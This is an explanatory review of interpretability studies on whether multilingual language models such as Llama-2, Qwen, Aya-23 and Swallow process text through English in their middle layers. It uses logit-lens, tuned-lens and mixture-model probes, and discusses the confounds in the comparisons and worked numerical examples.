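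Gemma 2 27B also has the highest English match rate in the study by Schut and colleagues. Both results can be right, because an English word can rank first at one layer and still be less likely than the native word at most others. The tasks also differ. The multiple-choice prompt here contains the answers in the question's language but not in English, so the model can raise the probability of the native words by copying them. Copying also weakened or removed the English phase for some languages in Llama-2. Larger models may be better at copying, which would look like a move away from English.

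Lim and colleagues argue that processing in separate languages hurts performance. Languages in which a model leaned further from English generally had lower accuracy and benefited less from what the model had learned in other languages, although this link was weaker in larger models. The answers they decoded in English were also more accurate in most cases. However, the correlation does not show that leaning away from English causes the errors. A model that has learned little of a language may be able to do little more than copy words from the prompt, which would produce both a high ratio and wrong answers.

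The effect of scale does not appear in every model family. Llama-2 showed the same English phase at all three sizes, and Wu and colleagues found little difference between the small and large versions of Llama 3.

### Qwen between English and Chinese

Qwen comes from a Chinese company, so its middle layers might lean towards Chinese. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in Baichuan-2, which they describe as a Chinese-dominant model. When it read English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese and only its final layers were closer to English. Llama 3 showed the same pattern with the two languages swapped. The Baichuan-2 result comes from one model at one size, but it suggests that English has no special status beyond its share of the training text.

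Takase and Honda estimate that about three quarters of Qwen's training text is English. Qwen is also strong in Chinese. They found that Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B solved maths problems at least about as well when writing out their reasoning in Chinese as in English. If the latent language follows the training mix, Qwen should lean towards English but show more Chinese than Llama does.

The English part of this prediction has good support. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They joined each layer's top-ranked tokens into words and ran a language identifier on them. In the 8B model, English dominated most layers. Of the five languages, only French recovered, and only partly, after layer 25 of 36. In the 32B model, the target language rose only after layer 55 of 64, about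 86% of the way through. Chinese took over at a similar point in Llama-2-70B.

Qwen often gave its final answer in English too. On exam questions written entirely in one language, Qwen-3-32B replied in that language only 45% of the time, averaged over the five languages and English. English in the middle layers may therefore have led to an English answer, which would not be the Llama-2 pattern. The identifier also does not take meaning into account, so it would count any English-looking word, including noise from the early layers. This may be why English seems to dominate in those layers, whereas Llama-2's early layers showed no dominant language.

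In a second experiment, which helps with the first of these problems, Tamo and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B and froze the rest. On exam questions with English instructions, the share of replies in the intended language rose from 8% to over 99%. The frozen layers still produced the same hidden states for any given input, so they still leaned towards English, but the model now answered in Spanish or Japanese. A model whose middle layers lean towards English can therefore answer reliably in another language, and a small change to the final layers is enough to determine the output language.

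*LinguaMap* provides less evidence about Chinese, which it did not test. The main evidence comes from *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026). Jinnai applied the lens at the first token of written reasoning in Qwen-3-8B and two models derived from it. Swallow had further pretraining in Japanese, and CAT-Thinking is a version of Swallow that Jinnai trained to reason in Japanese. On science questions in English, Qwen-3-8B shifted towards English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two. Before the shift to English, Jinnai saw many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3-8B and Swallow, while the tokens in CAT-Thinking seemed to be mostly Japanese.

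When a model is reading and writing English, Chinese tokens inside it are hard to explain as translation from the prompt. They are consistent with an internal space that has more than one strong language, but the observation comes from looking through examples rather than from a count. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so Jinnai's measure separates only English from non-English tokens. The first token of a reasoning trace is also weak evidence about the answer, since it often belongs to a stock opening. For instance, 85% of CAT-Thinking's traces began with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem.

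With a trained lens, the language that appears may also depend on the training text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trained one lens for Qwen3.5-9B on English text and another on Chinese text, and the two ranked different tokens first on 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer. For Ministral-3-8B, a recent model from Mistral AI, the range was 64% to 100%. This does not overturn the results above, because the plain logit lens needs no training text, but it makes trained lenses a poor way to tell whether a model is working in English or Chinese.

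*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses results from Qwen-2.5-3B to argue against a shared representation. It compares the lens's output for matching English and Swahili prompts using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The divergence rose from about 0.035 in the early layers to 0.15 in the middle and up to 0.24 in the late ones. According to the paper, it should have stayed flat until the end if the languages shared a representation. However, the result is weak evidence either way. The low early value may mean only that the lens produces similar noise for both prompts. The middle value is still low on this scale, and a gradual rise would also occur if the model misunderstood some of the Swahili.

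### Reasoning models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning may work out an answer internally before they write it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied this in three Qwen 2.5 models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They gave the models maths problems in 11 languages and had them reason in the language of the question. They then cut the reasoning short at various points and asked for the answer.

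Without written reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model solved about a fifth of the school-level problems in English, French and Chinese on the first attempt. This ability was much weaker in Swahili and Telugu, and it almost disappeared on competition problems. Memorization explains some of the success. When the researchers changed one number in problems that the models could solve without written reasoning, the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time.

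Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct number at each layer. Within each model, the curves were very similar in all 11 languages. This suggests that the layers do comparable work whatever the language of the problem, but it does not reveal a latent language, because the answer is the same numeral in every language.

To answer that question, Liu and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same problem in English and other languages. German, Chinese, Russian and other well-resourced languages were close to English, while Japanese and Telugu were further away. German stayed close even when the model got the answer wrong, so reaching the same number does not fully explain the similarity. Thai was closer to English when the answer was right. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models reason along a path centred on English. But similarity scores cannot distinguish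 a space built around English from one that the well-resourced languages share and that belongs to none of them.

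## Logit-lens results in models trained on less English

If the English phase comes from the training data, it should shrink or switch to another language in models trained on less English. One sign of this is that Baichuan-2's middle layers lean towards Chinese even when the input is English. Another is that *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the middle layers of Qwen 1.5, although Tamo and colleagues later found plenty in Qwen 3. Zhong and colleagues compared models more systematically, applying the logit lens to Llama-2 and to eight models specialized in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic.

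### Eight models in four languages

For each language, the team chose one continued-pretraining model and one balanced model. The table lists the language shares the team reports, which for the continued-pretraining models cover only the added training.

| Language | Continued-pretraining model | Added training text | Balanced model | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow-13B (from Llama-2) | 90% Japanese, 10% English | LLM-jp-3-13B | 48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English |
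| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2-13B (from Llama-2) | 100% Chinese | Baichuan2-13B | Shares not disclosed |
| French | Claire-Mistral-7B (from Mistral) | 100% French | Lucie-7B | 32.1% French, 33.3% English, 34.6% other |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic-7B (from Llama-2) | 75% Arabic, 25% English | Jais-6.7B | 29.4% Arabic, 59.0% English, 11.6% other |

"Balanced" is a loose label here, since Jais saw twice as much English as Arabic. The figures for added training also understate the share of English in the continued-pretraining models' overall training. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, puts Swallow's added training at 100 billion tokens, on top of Llama-2's two trillion. Swallow's overall training was therefore about 86% English and 4% Japanese.

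Swallow was trained on roughly 92 billion tokens of Japanese, compared with 150 billion for LLM-jp-v2.0, the balanced model in the earlier version. But it was trained on twelve times as much English as LLM-jp-v2.0. A difference between the two may therefore have more to do with the amount of English in their training data than the amount of Japanese.

### Scoring words of several tokens

The word list consists of 166 Japanese-Chinese pairs that have the same meaning but differ in writing, such as 準備 and 准备 ("preparation"). The researchers used GPT-4 to translate the words into the other languages. Some pairs begin with the same character, as 音楽 and 音乐 ("music") do, so the first token may not show which language the word belongs to. They therefore scored the whole word:

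P(word) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token n | all earlier tokens)

To obtain each later factor, they fed the correct earlier tokens into the model and applied the lens again at the same layer.

The new score is stricter than that of Wendler and colleagues, who counted only the beginnings of words, but it penalizes words that the tokenizer splits finely. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a one-token word scores 0.8 and a six-token word only 0.26. Llama-2 splits many Japanese characters into three byte tokens each, so a two-character word can take six tokens. Swallow's vocabulary has 43,176 tokens and LLM-jp-v2.0's has 96,867, compared with Llama-2's 32,000. These larger vocabularies alone could make Japanese look stronger in the two Japanese models, even if their hidden states leaned no further towards it.

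### English, a mixture, or the model's own language

Each model did the cloze task in its specialized language. English again appeared in Llama-2's middle layers for all four languages. In the continued-pretraining models, the specialized language appeared from the early layers, but most of them still relied mainly on English. The balanced models favoured their specialized language from the early layers and showed little English.

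This is the order one would expect from the training data, and it is evidence against the idea that multilingual models need English as an intermediate step. Swallow's mixture of languages also makes sense given how much of its total training was in English.

French was the exception, as Lucie-7B, the balanced French model, sometimes gave English words a higher probability than French ones. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to shared vocabulary. They had removed direct overlaps, but some of the English answers are also valid French words with similar meanings, so the lens may have decoded French words that looked like English. This is plausible, but Lucie was also trained on slightly more English than French, which could explain the result too, and the word list cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

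Claire-Mistral, the other French model, showed little French in its middle layers in any of the translation tests, and shared vocabulary does not explain this. Its added training text was entirely French, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how much text there was. The Arabic models also gave their Arabic answers low probabilities. The researchers could not check GPT-4's Arabic translations and suspect that some were not the usual words.

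*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) adds evidence for the Japanese result. It identified the language of whatever the lens decoded instead of tracking particular words. The questions were about facts, such as the name of Japan's prime minister, and followed long distracting passages. In LLM-jp-3, the most stable latent language was Japanese in nine of the ten settings with Japanese questions and English in twelve of the fifteen with English questions. In Qwen 2.5, it was English in 33 of 35 settings. However, Qwen answered almost none of the Japanese questions correctly, while LLM-jp-3 answered up to 27% correctly. For Gemma 3, the language-identification tool usually labelled the latent language on Japanese questions as Chinese when the distracting text was Japanese, perhaps because the two languages share characters.

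### From a relative of the source to a relative of the target

Zhong and colleagues tested translation between English, French, Chinese and Japanese in every direction. They treated English and French as one similar pair and Chinese and Japanese as another. In the Japanese models, a source language closer to Japanese raised the probability of Japanese words in the earlier middle layers, while a closer target language raised it in the later middle layers. The Chinese models showed the same pattern for Chinese.

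In one example, the models had to translate the French *préparation* into Chinese. The lens decoded the English fragment "prepar" in Llama-2, the Japanese 準備 in LLM-jp-3, and both in Swallow. In balanced models, the word in the language closest to the source tends to become more probable first, followed by the word in the language closest to the target, and finally the word in the target language itself. The researchers call this a "probabilistic cascade".

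The cascade may also explain an exception in the 2024 version. Zhong and colleagues found that Swallow showed more Japanese when translating from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese, even though Chinese is a closer target to Japanese than French is. They suspected that French-Chinese word pairs had got into the training data. If the source language matters as well as the target, the Chinese source is enough to explain the extra Japanese.

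The team describes the model as selecting a latent language by its similarity to the source and target. But the two-axis picture of a concept space produces the same sequence without any selection. Imagine a model that has seen equal amounts of English and Japanese and much less Chinese. With the concept component first and the language component second, its word vectors could be:

- "music" = (0.8, −0.6)
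- 音楽 (Japanese) = (0.8, 0.6)
- 音乐 (Chinese) = (0.6, 0.8)

All three vectors have a length of 1. The concept component of the hidden state stays at 5 while its language component moves steadily towards Chinese, starting slightly on the European side because the source word is French. The logits are:

| Hidden state | "music" | 音楽 | 音乐 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −1) | **4.6** | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| (5, 2) | 2.8 | **5.2** | 4.6 |
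| (5, 10) | −2.0 | 10.0 | **11.0** |

The logit lens decodes the English word, then the Japanese word, then the Chinese word. The Japanese word ranks highest in the middle because it lies between the other two and is well aligned with the concept, so this order is not evidence that the model translates through a Japanese word.

An experiment in the 2024 version gives this picture some support. Zhong and colleagues took 30 English-Japanese word pairs and averaged the difference between Swallow's hidden states at layers 26 and 40. When they added this average to a layer-26 state, the lens's top tokens changed from English to Japanese. The largest changes were confined to a few dimensions. They interpret these dimensions as carrying the language and the others as carrying the meaning. However, they did not run the altered state through the remaining layers, so the experiment shows only that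 the lens decodes that state differently.

Copying could also produce part of the cascade. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50% English and 6.25% each of eight other languages. Early in training, up to 56% of its answers to word-translation prompts were copies of a word in the prompt. It began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations only after about 11 billion tokens of training. Under the logit lens, a few layers strongly favoured the source word, while most others slightly favoured the translation. If a model copies characters from a Chinese source word and Japanese uses the same characters, the lens could register them as Japanese.

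### Questions whose answer depends on the country

A translated word has the same meaning in every language, so these tests cannot show whether the latent language affects the content of an answer. To test this, Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers differ by country, such as which mountain is the highest. They asked each model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and saved its two answers as references. Then they asked about "our country" in Japanese and tracked the probability of each reference answer through the layers. They did the same for China, France and Saudi Arabia.

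When the question was in Japanese, Llama-2 favoured the American answer in most of the middle layers and moved to the Japanese one only near the end. Sometimes its final answer was still the American one. For example, when asked for the official language of "our country", it had Japanese among its intermediate predictions but answered 英語, "English". Swallow and LLM-jp-3 favoured the Japanese answers from earlier layers. When the question was in English, all three models favoured the American answers.

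This experiment does not fully separate culture from language. The American reference answer is an English word and the Japanese one is a Japanese word, so the American answer could gain probability simply because English words gain probability in Llama-2's middle layers. If the lens decoded "Mount Fuji" in English, that would not count towards either answer.

In a more telling example from the 2024 version, Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama-2's middle layers favoured "September" or "nine" before the model output April. Swallow also produced the wrong month at one layer, but wrote it with the Japanese character for nine. Both errors matched the American school year, even though the question named Japan. If this holds beyond a single question, the bias towards English affects which concept the model represents first, as well as which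 words lie closest to a neutral concept.

### Japanese tokens in Aya-23

LLM-jp and Baichuan-2 each specialize in two languages, whereas Aya-23 covers 23. Trinley and colleagues compared Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B on 54 word-translation tasks. For each of 13 languages, they added up the logit-lens probabilities of the correct word and its synonyms at every layer.

When the models translated from English into Chinese, the logit lens showed mostly English in Llama 3.1 until the final layers, and mostly Chinese throughout Chinese-LLaMA-2. In Aya-23, it showed several languages between layers 20 and 27 of 32, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Across all tasks, Aya-23's probabilities differed significantly from Llama 3.1's in eight of the 13 languages. English was still the strongest language in Aya-23, so the researchers consider their hypothesis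 of multilingual processing only partly supported. This is consistent with results from the larger Aya-23-35B, in which Schut and colleagues found English equivalents for about half of the words.

The Japanese tokens are weaker evidence than they seem because Trinley and colleagues could not remove every overlap between Japanese and Chinese words. The English tokens in this example are also ambiguous because English was the source language. The study found that the output language affected the probabilities of 12 languages, while the input language affected those of only seven. But this analysis covered all layers, including the final ones, where the model is about to write in the output language anyway.

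Chinese-LLaMA-2 leaned more towards Chinese here than the cloze results would suggest, since most continued-pretraining models relied mainly on English in that task. Translating into Chinese is a different task from filling in a Chinese sentence, and this version of the model had also been instruction-tuned on millions of example requests and replies in Chinese.

Aya-23's pretraining data may not be balanced either. Trinley and colleagues describe it as balanced, but Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Aya 23*, say only that it includes 23 languages. They describe only the sample used to train the tokenizer as balanced.

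### Finding the answer and putting it into words

A model can find the right concept and still fail to express it in the target language. Llama-2's failure on the Estonian cloze task suggested this. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often it happens in Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had both models translate 400 words (100 each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages.

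They decoded the last ten layers and counted the task as solved if any layer before the final one gave a correct translation in any language other than the source. They then calculated how much of the failure occurred after that point:

translation-loss share = (words correct at an earlier layer − words correct at the end) / words wrong at the end

Suppose the correct concept appears in a model's middle layers for 80 of 100 words, but the model writes only 40 of the words correctly in the target language. The translation-loss share of the 60 failures is then (80 − 40) / 60, or 67%. In the other 20 failures, the correct concept never appeared in the middle layers.

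This share exceeded 50% for 65% of the language pairs in Aya-23 and 78% in Llama 3.1. It was highest for target languages with little training data and reached 91% when Llama 3.1 translated from Spanish into Marathi. When translating from Telugu, Aya-23 found the concept for only about 25% of the words, compared with 85% for Spanish, so most of its errors came before it had to express the answer. In a small check on four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 found the concept about as often as the smaller model but expressed it correctly more often.

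The method probably overstates the loss. A middle-layer answer can be correct at any of several layers and in any of dozens of languages, while the final answer is checked once, in one language. A model that merely copied the Spanish word *animal* would also appear to have found the concept, because the word is correct English too. The two stages are also not fully separate. In Aya-23, the rate of correct middle-layer answers was 33 percentage points higher for Spanish into English than for Spanish into Amharic, although the model had to understand the same Spanish words.

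Of the correct answers that the lens decoded from the middle layers, 48.5% were in English for Llama 3.1 and 30.7% for Aya-23. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages. English was the most common language in both models, though the instructions were always in English, which may have raised its share. If the models had to produce an English word before translating it, nearly all of these answers should have been in English. The figures fit better with a concept space that lies close to words in several languages.

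Bafna and colleagues found that this mix of languages hardly changed with the target language, except near the end. The cascade in the Japanese and Chinese models suggests that the target language has a stronger influence. The difference may arise because Bafna and colleagues averaged over three source languages and left out the last few layers when they counted languages. Another possible explanation is that a model with two strong languages switches between them more visibly than one with many.

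### Confounds in comparing training mixes

Models trained on less English also differ from Llama-2 in other ways, so the effects are hard to separate. Developers often change the tokenizer when they add a language. Chinese-LLaMA-2's vocabulary has about 20,000 more tokens than Llama-2's, and Aya-23's has 256,000 in total. When a language has more whole-word tokens, it can show up in the lens in more ways, and the model may also process it differently.

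Much of the evidence for a latent language other than English involves Japanese and Chinese, whose shared script can be mistaken for a shared latent language. Arabic would be a cleaner test because no other language in Zhong and colleagues' study uses its script, but the Arabic word list is the only one they could not check.

Continued-pretraining models also inherit much of their structure from the base model. Claire-Mistral started from Mistral while the other three started from Llama-2, so the French result may reflect the base model as well as the language. The order of training could also matter, since most of Swallow's Japanese training came at the end, whereas a balanced model trains on both languages throughout.

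Instruction tuning seems to be a smaller problem. Bayazit and colleagues expected it to move the latent language towards English but found little systematic change. Checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining differed considerably more. Instruction tuning is therefore less likely to explain the contrast between Aya-23 and the Llama models, although Bayazit and colleagues did not test the heavily Chinese tuning that Chinese-LLaMA-2 received.

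### Two models from one checkpoint

Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OPENSEAL*, removed several of these confounds. They continued pretraining two copies of a checkpoint of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on four trillion tokens of mostly English text. One copy received parallel data, in which each English sentence appears next to its translation into one of ten languages, including Chinese, and the other received separate texts in the ten languages. Both trained on 34.7 billion tokens with the same architecture, tokenizer and settings, and neither was instruction-tuned. In each case, a quarter of the data was English text of the kind OLMo 2 had already seen, included to preserve its existing skills.

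The team then applied the lens to a Chinese cloze task at successive checkpoints. The English phase appeared in both models and persisted throughout training. It was pronounced around layer 24 of 32, and Chinese became stronger in the deeper layers. The models differed mainly around layer 30, where Chinese overtook English early and abruptly in the model trained on separate texts, but gradually and only late in training in the model trained on parallel data. English also stayed higher in layers 30 and 31 of the parallel-data model.

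Continued training had its clearest effect on the layers just before the output. Similarly, when Jinnai trained a Japanese version of Qwen 3 to reason in Japanese, the logit-lens results changed mainly in the last few layers. This may be why continued-pretraining models keep so much English in their middle layers.

The model with more English in its late layers also translated better out of English. It averaged 31.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 24.2 for the other model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that more English in these layers reflects better transfer between languages.

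However, unlike the separate texts, the parallel data pairs sentences with the same meaning, and it also contains more English (8.8 billion of its 26 billion tokens). Counting the repeated OLMo 2 text, about half of the added training for the model given parallel data was English, compared with a quarter for the model given separate texts. The team also trained a third model that kept the English half of the parallel data but replaced the translations with unrelated text. Its score for translating out of English fell to 22.0, so the pairing matters for translation. The team did not report lens results for this model, so it remains unclear whether the pairing or the extra English strengthened the English phase.

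The comparison also covers only a narrow range of training mixes. Text in the ten added languages makes up less than 1% of each model's total training data, so both models are still English-centric. To test balanced models in the same way, researchers would have to train them from scratch, as *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) does with small models that have the same tokenizer design and training data ranging from 90% to 20% English.

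Even then, no single comparison can hold everything constant. A bilingual model sees less English than an English-only model trained for the same number of steps, and has to train for longer to see the same amount. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares the models both at equal steps and at equal amounts of English, each with and without shared documents.

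## How much of the English comes from the probe

Most of the studies so far compare models through a single probe, the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues compare three probes by applying them to the same hidden states in up to 12 models and 27 languages. Each probe gives a probability for every language on a fixed list. The most likely language often differed between probes. The plain logit lens leaned most towards English, while the other two usually favoured the language of the task.

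### Three probes

The raw logit lens applies the unembedding matrix U to a layer's state as if the updates from all the remaining layers were zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the later layers add a similar vector to every state, U is suited to states that include that vector, and a state without it may decode into nonsense. Layers can also represent the same information along different directions, which the raw lens does not correct for.

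Their tuned lens replaces the missing updates with a trained estimate:

raw lens: scores = U · norm(h)

tuned lens: scores = U · norm(A(j)h + b(j))

Here, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before U. The matrix A(j) and the vector b(j) make up the correction for layer j, which is the same for every text. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the model stays unchanged. Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on web text balanced across 27 languages.

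The third probe does not use the vocabulary at all. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, developed it to test whether one language dominates a model's processing of the others. They run sentences in each language through the model and collect the hidden states at one layer. Principal component analysis reduces these states to the directions in which they vary most, keeping 98% of the variance. They then fit one Gaussian distribution, a cloud with a centre and a spread, to each language's states. Together, the clouds form a Gaussian mixture model, which gives every new state a probability for each language:

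P(language | h) = density of that language's cloud at h / sum of all clouds' densities at h

Suppose the states varied in only one direction, with English centred on 0, French on 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The mixture model would rate a state at 1.5 as 73% French and 27% English. It would rate a state at −6 as almost certainly English, even though that state is far from both centres, because the French centre is even further away. The model has no category for states that resemble none of the languages.

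### Entropy, dominance, pivots and agreement

Bayazit and colleagues summarize each probe's output with several measures. Suppose that a model is translating from Turkish into French and a probe gives 50% to English, 30% to Turkish and 20% to French. Here the researchers calculate entropy over languages instead of tokens:

H = −sum over languages of q × log q

The entropy in this example is 1.49 bits, close to the 1.58 bits of an even three-way split. Dominance is the probability of the top language, here 50%. The pivot rate is the share of prompts whose top language is not the language of the task. This prompt counts as a pivot because its top language is English. Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same top language.

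A "pivot" here is only the language ranked first, and does not mean that the model passes through English. Even a split of 34%, 33% and 33% would produce a pivot. In their analysis of training, Bayazit and colleagues therefore count only confident pivots, where the top language has a probability of at least 60%.

Percentages can also hide how weak a signal is. The lens's scores for the candidate words do not add up to 1, so the researchers divide them by their total before calculating these measures. Scores of 0.002 for English and 0.001 for French then become 67% and 33%, as scores of 0.6 and 0.3 would.

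### Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus on known answers

For tasks with known answers, Bayazit and colleagues took the copy, cloze and translation formats and the first-token scoring from the original Llama-2 study. They used 414 prompts each for copying and cloze, and 16,146 for translation between nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Turkish. English was neither the source nor the target in the main translation results.

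With the raw lens, the English word often had a high probability across the layers of Llama-2-7B. Its probability was lower in Aya-23-8B and lower still in Apertus-8B, where the target-language probability rose earlier and was more consistently the highest in the later layers. The language signal was weak in the early layers of all three models. In the later layers, it was clearest on the copying task. The cloze task produced lower peaks and more competing languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23.

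Since the probe and the prompts were the same for all three models, the probe alone cannot explain this order. However much English the raw lens adds, Llama-2 differs from Apertus in a way that makes English words easier to decode. The comparison is imperfect because the probe depends on each model's vocabulary, and Aya-23's is eight times the size of Llama-2's. Bayazit and colleagues also kept words that share their first token with their English translation, whereas Wendler and colleagues had removed them. A shared token counts towards both languages and can inflate the result for English, particularly when the answer is in French.

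The order matches the three models' exam scores. Bayazit and colleagues also report how well each model predicts text. The table shows this in bits per sentence over 21 languages and in bits per byte over 27, where lower numbers are better.

| Model | Exam questions | Bits per sentence | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | 138.3 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | 148.8 | 1.05 |
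| EuroLLM-9B | 43.3% | 149.2 | 1.11 |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | 172.0 | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | 181.1 | 1.30 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | 170.0 | 1.22 |

Apertus leads on all three measures, but Llama-2 predicts text slightly better than Aya-23, which has much less English in its middle layers. Low exam scores are also hard to interpret, since Llama-2 scores barely above the much older GPT-2, at 26.2%. Apertus is therefore a convincing example of a more multilingual model that shows less English, but whether Aya-23 is another depends on the measure.

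### The same states in running text

Ordinary text has no list of correct words to look up, so Bayazit and colleagues used the lens to generate a short continuation from a middle layer at the midpoint of each prompt. They then ran a language identifier on the continuation. The prompts included 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English.

The raw lens gave English much more probability here than in the tasks with known answers. The tuned lens moved the average towards the language of the question, and the mixture model also gave that language more probability than the raw lens did. The raw lens and the mixture model differed most in models with moderate multilingual ability. In Llama 3.1, for example, the raw lens still gave English a large share at layers where the mixture model already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, both gave English little probability.

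Part of this difference follows from the design of the probes. Halfway through a French question, the model will probably predict more French. The tuned lens is trained to match that prediction, and the mixture model is fitted to states from text in each language, so both may favour French even if the model also uses English. The problem with the raw lens is that its continuations were hard to interpret for some models, and a language identifier has to label even meaningless fragments.

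The layer-by-layer patterns also varied by model. Under the mixture model, Llama-2 pivoted to both English and other languages, Aya-23 pivoted towards English in a limited range of layers, and Apertus pivoted almost entirely to languages other than English. OLMo-2, trained mostly on English, showed high dominance through nearly all of its layers, which suggests that it keeps the languages apart. A model can therefore be trained mostly on English without its states for French text coming to resemble those for English text.

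Bayazit and colleagues followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through ten matched checkpoints, from 210 billion to about four trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, the mixture model was confident from the first checkpoint, whereas the lens results settled only after the first 20% to 30% of this period. Confident pivots remained rare under the mixture model but slowly increased under the lens. In Apertus, the results from both probes changed sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and dominance in the late layers then reached about 90%.

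Agreement between the two probes stayed low throughout training, especially in Apertus. This is compatible with both probes giving English little probability on the exam questions in Apertus, because averages can match even when the top languages for individual prompts differ. High dominance therefore doesn't indicate that a reading is correct.

The number of candidate languages affected the curves more than the subject of the exam questions, which made little difference. With 21 candidates instead of nine, dominance was generally lower and the pivot rate higher, since the probability was split among more options. Pivot rates from studies with different language lists are therefore not directly comparable.

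### Does the tuned lens correct the reading or erase the English?

Bayazit and colleagues accept that their tuned lens may partly erase an English signal, the reason Wendler and colleagues had rejected the method. The two-axis example from the Llama-2 experiments shows how this could happen. Its vectors were (0.9, −0.3) for "flower" and (0.6, 0.8) for 花, where the first number represents the concept and the second represents the language. We can add a third number, zero for both words, that records that the prompt calls for Chinese.

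Suppose the middle-layer state is (5, 0, 2). The raw lens ignores the third number and scores "flower" at 4.5 and 花 at 3.0. The later layers would use the third number to move the state towards Chinese, and the tuned lens can learn to do the same, for instance by adding 1.5 times the third number to the second. The state becomes (5, 3, 2), which scores 花 at 5.4 and "flower" at 3.6. Both readings are accurate, because the original state lies closer to the English word but also contains the information that the answer should be in Chinese.

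Now suppose that the model has written the English word into its hidden state, giving (4.5, −1.5, 2). The same correction produces (4.5, 1.5, 2), and 花 still scores highest, by 3.9 to 3.6. The tuned lens would show Chinese whether the model works in a neutral concept space or translates from English, so the lack of English in its output is not evidence against translation.

However, the tuned lens applies the same correction to every text, so its output can distinguish a Chinese answer from a French one only if the hidden states already differ. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the directions that most influenced the tuned lens tended to change the model's own output disproportionately. The early appearance of the target language under a tuned lens is therefore evidence that the model already represents which language to use.

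What a fitted lens decodes also depends on the text used to fit it, as *Sparse Readout Prism* showed for English and Chinese. Most of the tests used the Jacobian lens, a newer method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This lens estimates how small changes to a middle-layer state affect the final layer, averaged over many prompts. Given a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, a lens fitted on English text decoded "London" from layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B. A lens fitted on Chinese text decoded 伦敦, the Chinese name for London, from the same state. For 39 of 80 prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese one.

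Random variation between fitting texts does not explain this. In Ministral-3-8B, refitting a lens on different text in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts. Lenses closely related to the tuned lens showed the problem too. In Qwen3.5-9B, their English and Chinese versions disagreed on 24% to 94% of prompts, depending on the layer. Fewer prompts switched script with 300 fitting texts than with 100. Bayazit and colleagues used balanced text, which avoids an obvious tilt towards English, but another mixture might have given different percentages.

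### Biases of the raw lens

The raw lens avoids this problem, but it systematically favours some tokens regardless of the input text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large sample of text and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an English model that predates Llama, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

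If the lens generally favors English tokens, it will exaggerate the role of English in a multilingual model. But this preference would raise "house" as much as "flower", so it cannot explain why Llama-2's middle layers yield the English word with the right meaning. It could still affect whether "flower" or 花 ranks first once the model's internal state contains the concept. The correct English word is therefore good evidence that the model has identified the concept, but weaker evidence that English has a special role in identifying it.

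The bias need not favour English in every model. Belrose and colleagues found that in the multilingual model BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the raw lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers, so its output on a French prompt would look French.

### What the mixture model measures

Shani and Basirat first applied the mixture model to two multilingual models, BLOOM and mGPT, with 100 sentences in each of nine languages. The clouds overlapped most in the middle layers, but no single language's cloud contained the others. At the strictest threshold, the tokens that fell into another language's cloud were mainly function words, cognates and shared vocabulary. This is evidence against the models translating everything into one language, at least for these two, which are fairly small and have diverse training data.

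The most common error was assigning tokens to Hindi. In one model, 35% of the Czech tokens fell in the Hindi cloud and only 2% in the English cloud. The model probably doesn't process Czech through Hindi. Shani and Basirat suggest that the errors may come from the Devanagari script, especially its punctuation, or from the makeup of the training data. The shape of the clouds could also contribute, since a widely spread cloud captures outlying states from other languages.

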